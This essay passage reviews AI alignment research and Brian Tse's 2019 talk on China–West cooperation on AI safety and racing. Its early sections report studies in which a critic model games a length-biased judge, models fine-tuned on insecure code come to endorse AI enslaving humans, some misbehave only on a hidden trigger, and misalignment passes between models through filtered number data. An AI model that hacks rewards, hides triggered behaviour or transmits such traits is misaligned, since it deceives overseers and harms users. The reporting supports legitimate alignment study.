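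Debate also helps human judges somewhat. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about little-known science and technology, and collected 507 human judgments over five experiments. About half the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised the share who picked the true one of two statements from 41.3% to 57.6%. That is not far above guessing, though a weighted vote among several judges reached 65.3%. A single AI adviser, arguing for an answer that might be true or false, didn't help. AI judges benefited less consistently from debate. In one version of the experiment, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to about 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

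These experiments used debate to judge answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used it to train a model, which is its role in the map. RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which an AI provides the reward, and reward hacking means exploiting flaws in a reward. The researchers, who included Shah, trained a Gemini model to solve competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker Gemini model judged each solution eight times. If it accepted the solution six times, the solver received a reward of 0.75. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic that attacked the solution before the judge voted, and the critic received the remaining 0.25.

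Without the critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the solutions got worse. Adding the critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the last two. That gain is modest, but accuracy also stayed close to its peak, which matters more because nobody can tell when to stop training without an answer key.

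The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased toward long answers. A 150-word limit stopped this, but also kept the critic from explaining complicated mistakes properly. Kenton and colleagues think that in debate training the players will probably end up fooling the judge unless researchers restrict them. The results are good evidence that debate can improve a training objective on problems where researchers could check afterwards whether it had.

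### Checking what the system has learned

A better teacher scores a system more accurately, but the maze program learned to chase arrows even though its scoring was perfect. Inner alignment methods aim to find or prevent such errors.

With adversarial training, researchers would paint arrows in dead ends and train the program on those mazes until it ignored the arrows. They can do this only for situations they can think of and construct. A model that behaves well until it reads the news of 2040 would pass their tests, because they can't write that news convincingly.

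Transparency means looking inside the model to see what its decisions depend on. If researchers could find the part of the maze program that detects red and show that it controls the steering, they would not need to guess which maze exposes the fault. Verification means proving mathematically that the program behaves correctly on every input of a given kind. A ten-by-ten grid of squares, each open or walled, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible layouts (about 10³⁰), too many to test one by one, so a proof would have to cover them all at once. The proof also needs a formal definition of correct behavior, which is easy to write for "reaches the exit" but which nobody has for "does not deceive its operator".

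Training a model on a narrow task can also change its behavior far outside that task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of coding requests answered with code that contained security holes, with no comment or warning. The model learned to write insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began to assert that AI should enslave humans and to give harmful advice in reply to innocent questions unrelated to code. The researchers call this emergent misalignment. On a selected set of questions, 20% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none before the training, and the figure for the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50%.

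They also ran comparisons to find the cause. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. The model apparently learned something about the intentions behind the code as well as the code itself. The researchers chose a bad training objective on purpose, so the insecure code is an outer alignment failure. The spread to other subjects is an inner alignment problem, because nothing in the objective rewarded opinions about enslaving people.

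The results are discouraging for adversarial training because Betley and colleagues could produce models that misbehaved only when the user's message contained a particular trigger, such as a certain word. Testers who didn't know the trigger would probably see a well-behaved model. Transparency has slightly better prospects. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activity as it read test questions before any narrow training, and used it to partly predict how well aligned the model's answers to those questions would be afterwards.

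Misalignment can also pass from one model to another. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which researchers used the insecure code to make GPT-4.1 misaligned, then had it write number sequences. They removed every sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. The second model could still become misaligned. Amplification trains each new model on answers that earlier models helped to write, so Ben could approve every answer and still pass on a fault from the models that helped him.

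## Forecasts, strategy research and cooperation with China

A lab that knows how to align its systems still has to go to the trouble of doing it, and a lab that fears falling behind may not. Brian Tse spoke about a difficult case of this problem, where the labs are in countries that distrust each other. His argument has three steps:

1. AI brings risks that China and the West share: accidents, misuse, and a race in which developers give up safety for speed.
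2. Countries that compete can still cooperate on risks they share.
3. So labs, researchers and governments on both sides should start now.

For the second step he pointed to the end of smallpox, the recovery of the ozone layer and the seven decades since anyone used a nuclear weapon in war. The smallpox campaign shows that rivals can cooperate, since the United States and the Soviet Union both supported it during the Cold War. The nuclear comparison is closer to AI, though, because a country that slows its AI work for safety might lose power, and neither rival lost any by vaccinating people.

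### Accidents and misuse

Tse gave the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 as an example of an accident. Trading algorithms helped wipe about $1 trillion off American share prices within minutes, and the shock spread to markets abroad. He cited two precedents for cooperation, a nuclear security centre in Beijing that both governments fund and the Chinese company Baidu's decision to join the Partnership on AI, a mostly Western association of companies and nonprofits. He wanted researchers from both sides to attend the safety workshops at machine learning conferences, and he wanted labs to test their systems on shared safety benchmarks. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) could set technical standards for reliability.

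Misuse is harder to deal with, because withholding a model, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2, achieves little if any other lab releases an equally good one a month later. After the GPT-2 controversy, the Partnership on AI held a seminar on openness. According to Tse, the participants did not decide whether to restrict publication, but agreed that any rules for reviewing research should be the same across the field. He thought such publication norms were a promising place for Chinese and foreign labs to start cooperating.

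His precedent was FIRST, an international forum of teams that respond to computer security incidents. Tse said it was founded because one of the first computer worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) attacked a major American company in 1989. According to FIRST's own history, the Morris worm had already disrupted the internet in November 1988, which led to the first response team, at Carnegie Mellon University, and then to others. The 1989 worm, known as WANK, spread through a network that NASA used, and the new teams coordinated poorly in responding to it. They founded FIRST in 1990. Tse may have confused the victim, a government agency, with the major American company that made the affected machines, Digital Equipment Corporation.

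The correction doesn't weaken Tse's argument much, because FIRST later admitted Chinese teams, and he counted eight. A more serious problem for the argument is that FIRST suspended the Chinese company Huawei in September 2019 because of new American export rules. The trade dispute disrupted cooperation even though everyone in FIRST wanted to stop worms.

### The Uber crash

Tse's example of racing was the self-driving Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. He said the car had detected her early enough to brake, but that engineers had turned off emergency braking because its sensitivity would make them look bad next to their competitors.

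The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates such accidents in the United States, confirmed the first half of this. In its preliminary report of May 2018, it wrote that Uber had disabled emergency braking while the car was under computer control, to make erratic driving less likely. Uber relied on the human operator to step in, but had not designed the system to alert her.

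The final report, from November 2019, distinguishes between two braking systems. Volvo had built one into the car, and Uber switched it off whenever its own software was driving, so that the two would not interfere with each other. Uber's software could also brake, but it waited one second after detecting an emergency, in case of a false alarm. It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded its earlier data about her path. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, so only 0.2 seconds remained after the delay. In simulations that Volvo ran, its own system avoided the crash in 17 of 20 variations.

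The investigators gave the probable cause of the crash as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and said Uber's poor safety procedures contributed. They did not attribute it to fear of competitors. Press reporting does make Tse's explanation of competitive pressure plausible. *The New York Times* reported in March 2018 that Uber's cars were struggling to average 13 miles between human interventions, while its rival Waymo claimed about 5,600, and that the team was preparing a demonstration ride for the chief executive. But a company with no competitors would also want to stop its cars from braking for plastic bags, so the crash is better evidence of a trade-off between safety and smooth driving than of a race between companies.

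### When rivals have a reason to be careful

In the discussion after his talk, Tse said game theory suggests that parties are more likely to cooperate when they share large benefits and large dangers. He didn't explain the details, but a small example shows why this could be right.

Suppose two labs compete for a prize worth 100. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning. If only one rushes, it wins unless there is a disaster, which has a 20% chance of happening and leaves both labs with nothing. If both rush, the risk of disaster is still 20%, and each lab is equally likely to win if it is avoided. The table shows one lab's average result.

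| The lab's choice | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, loser gets 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Rush, loser gets 0 | 80 | 40 |
| Careful, loser gets 70 | 85 | 56 |
| Rush, loser gets 70 | 80 | 68 |

If the loser gets nothing, rushing is better whatever the rival does, so both labs rush and get 40 when they could have had 50. If the loser gets 70, being careful is the best response to a careful rival. In general, with a prize V, a loser's share L and a probability of disaster p, this holds when

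(V + L)/2 > (1 − p)V, or equivalently L > (1 − 2p)V

So a larger shared benefit and a larger shared danger both help. But even in the lower half of the table, a lab's best response to a rival that rushes is to rush too. Each lab therefore needs some assurance about what the other will do.

Tse hoped to provide this through common knowledge, meaning that each side knows about the danger and knows that the other side knows. He cited Fu Ying, a senior Chinese diplomat, who had said that Chinese technologists and policymakers agree that AI threatens humankind, and he praised the Beijing AI Principles for warning against a malicious race. However, two labs may be safer if they agree that racing is dangerous but don't know exactly how far apart they are. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that choose how much safety to give up, and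 found that the danger rises as the teams learn more about each other's capabilities.

In another talk, *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe (2019) proposed raising the loser's share by having AI companies commit in advance to distribute a significant portion of their future profits. A bibliography dates the talk to 23 June 2019, the last day of the conference. Such a promise makes losing less painful only if the loser expects to receive some of the money, and a Chinese lab might well doubt that an American company would pay.

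### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

Tse's last recommendation, which he called the most ambitious, was that leading labs consider adopting the policies in the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018. In it, OpenAI promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start helping it. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

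Tse had been promoting the idea for some time. *Towards a global community of shared future in AGI* (Tse, 2019), which he presented at a conference in Asilomar, California, that January, included the sentence that introduces the promise, with his own Chinese translation.

If the labs in second and third place make this promise and the leader believes them, the leader can take its time. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is close enough and has good enough values. That judgement would be awkward with an American rival, and if the rival were Chinese, OpenAI would also need its own government's permission to help it with the most powerful technology OpenAI has.

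### Questions from the audience

Nathan Labenz, who moderated the discussion, asked whether relations between the two countries were as bad as newspapers reported. Tse admitted they were worrying, but said labs, academics and civil society could cooperate even where governments did not. He had also been thinking five, ten or even twenty years ahead, when more powerful AI should give everyone a stronger incentive to cooperate.

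Labenz then raised the possibility that the world would split into a Chinese sphere and everyone else. Tse mainly feared its effect on the research community. Chinese scientists might not get American visas, and American scientists might begin to worry about being seen with Chinese colleagues. This weakens his previous answer, because the private channels he was counting on depend on government decisions.

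Tse was asked whether people who work with both sides had already come under suspicion, and what they could do about it. He said only that this depended on their careers and other constraints. It was his least satisfying answer, since his plan needs such people. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours still encourages the work, though its guide, *China-related AI safety and governance*, includes a section of arguments against it.

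The last objection came from an audience member who assumed that the Communist Party had the final say on everything in China. Labenz asked whether any progress was possible without its approval. Tse disputed the assumption that government involvement is bad. If Tsinghua University wanted to hold an AI safety conference with some official backing, he thought that would be fine. He also recalled the scientist who had edited the genes of human babies in 2018. Hundreds of Chinese scientists condemned him, much as their British and American colleagues did, and the government began improving its regulations. The example shows that Chinese scientists can influence policy when the government has no strong reason to resist, but the government has far more to gain from AI than it had from one man's experiment in a small lab.

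Tse set aside industrial espionage, civil liberties and civil-military fusion (China's policy of sharing technology between civilian companies and the armed forces). He said he could not cover them properly in a short talk, which is fair, but they are the main reasons people oppose this kind of cooperation. For example, a method that makes image recognition more reliable in self-driving cars will also help drones find their targets.

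Later researchers have tried to separate the safer topics from the riskier ones. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio, Robert Trager and others, considers whether joint work on each topic would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. It concludes that shared protocols and ways of verifying what others do with AI may be suitable for cooperation. Tse had admired China's 1964 promise not to use nuclear weapons first, but did not know how anyone could verify a similar promise about AI.

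### How far behind China was

When an audience member asked who was ahead, Tse replied that China was "nowhere near" the United States in overall AI capabilities. He thought Chinese companies cared more about products and near-term profit than about ambitious research. American teams typically had two research scientists for every engineer, he said, and Chinese teams had the reverse. The director of Tencent's AI lab, who was interested in AGI, had just left for a university. Jeffrey Ding's index of data, hardware, talent and commercial activity put China's capabilities at about half of America's, according to 80,000 Hours' *Jeff Ding on China, its AI dream, and what we get wrong*.

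One of Tse's reasons was that China excelled at large engineering projects but was weaker at scientific breakthroughs. That reason is less convincing now, because building large language models turned out to involve a great deal of engineering, and teams with two engineers for every scientist may have been better prepared than he thought. The size of the gap also matters for racing, since a lab with a small lead could lose it by spending a few months on safety.

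### Forecasts and strategy research

None of the talks known to come from San Francisco was about forecasting itself, but Tse made a forecast when answering a question about relations between the two countries. He said that if AI became much more powerful within five to twenty years, they should have an incentive to cooperate. Seven years later AI is much more powerful, and analysts at Tsinghua CISS, a centre for security research in Beijing, write that both governments increasingly treat AI safety as a strategic issue. They add that mistrust has also grown. Tse was right about the incentive, but it has not been enough to overcome the rivalry.

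It is even harder to tell whether talks like his make any difference. Jade Leung addressed this in her 2019 talk *How can we see the impact of AI strategy research?*, which Stein-Perlman (2023) recommends to people making plans in the field. It is unclear whether she gave it in San Francisco. Leung was then head of research and partnerships at the Center for the Governance of AI in Oxford, according to the Future of Life Institute, which interviewed her that July. Tse's case shows why her question is difficult. He went on to found Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance, and The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* introduces him as its chief executive. If a Chinese lab now adopts a safety policy, the reason may be his work or a new regulation.

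Leung (2019) also gave a talk, *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance*, arguing that companies are better placed than governments to solve collective action problems in AI, and have the right incentives to do so in a way that benefits society. This fits Tse's hope that labs could cooperate while governments quarrelled. According to the UK government's AI Security Institute, Leung has since become its chief technology officer.

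### What became of the recommendations

The more modest recommendations did best. An ISO committee in which both countries take part has published standards on AI, including a 2021 report on testing how robust neural networks are. Chinese and Western scientists have met regularly since 2023 at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. But Baidu, the only Chinese company in the Partnership on AI, left in 2020, so one of Tse's precedents lasted less than two years.

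Shared publication norms did not develop. The Partnership on AI issued recommendations in 2021, but OpenAI published GPT-4 in 2023 without disclosing its size, while Chinese companies began to release the parameters of their best models. The two sides also disagree about the main danger. As The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* explains, Americans ask what the worst person could do with a downloaded model, while Chinese regulators focus on the business that offers it to the public. The regulators assume that hardly anyone can run such a large model at home, which is reasonable for a teenager acting alone but much less so for a criminal group with money.

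Governments made some progress on cooperation. China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, and a year later their presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a podcast with Tse and his colleague Kwan Yee Ng, calls international coordination "quite possible". An October commentary from the think tank Carnegie Endowment (2024) was more cautious. It called cooperation between China and the West politically challenging and often technically inadvisable, but recommended narrow talks between Britain and China on terrorist misuse of AI and loss of human control over it.

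By 2026 each country was also building its own institutions. China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Tsinghua CISS reports that some in American policy circles saw it as a reply to Pax Silica, a US-led coalition to secure the supply of chips and other materials for AI. Ideas still pass between the two countries fairly easily. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long essay on AI risk in January 2026, a popular Chinese technology account had summarised it faithfully by the next day, according to AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026). But Wong (2026), in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*, was still calling for joint risk assessment, coordination against malicious users and more academic collaboration, all of which Tse could have proposed in 2019.

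Other leading labs do not appear to have copied OpenAI's promise. Copying it could be awkward under American antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade. OpenAI made its promise alone, but if several labs adopted the same promise after discussing it with each other, as Tse's proposal might require, it would look more like an agreement. It would look even more like one once a lab acted on the promise, because that lab would then have arranged with a competitor to stop competing.
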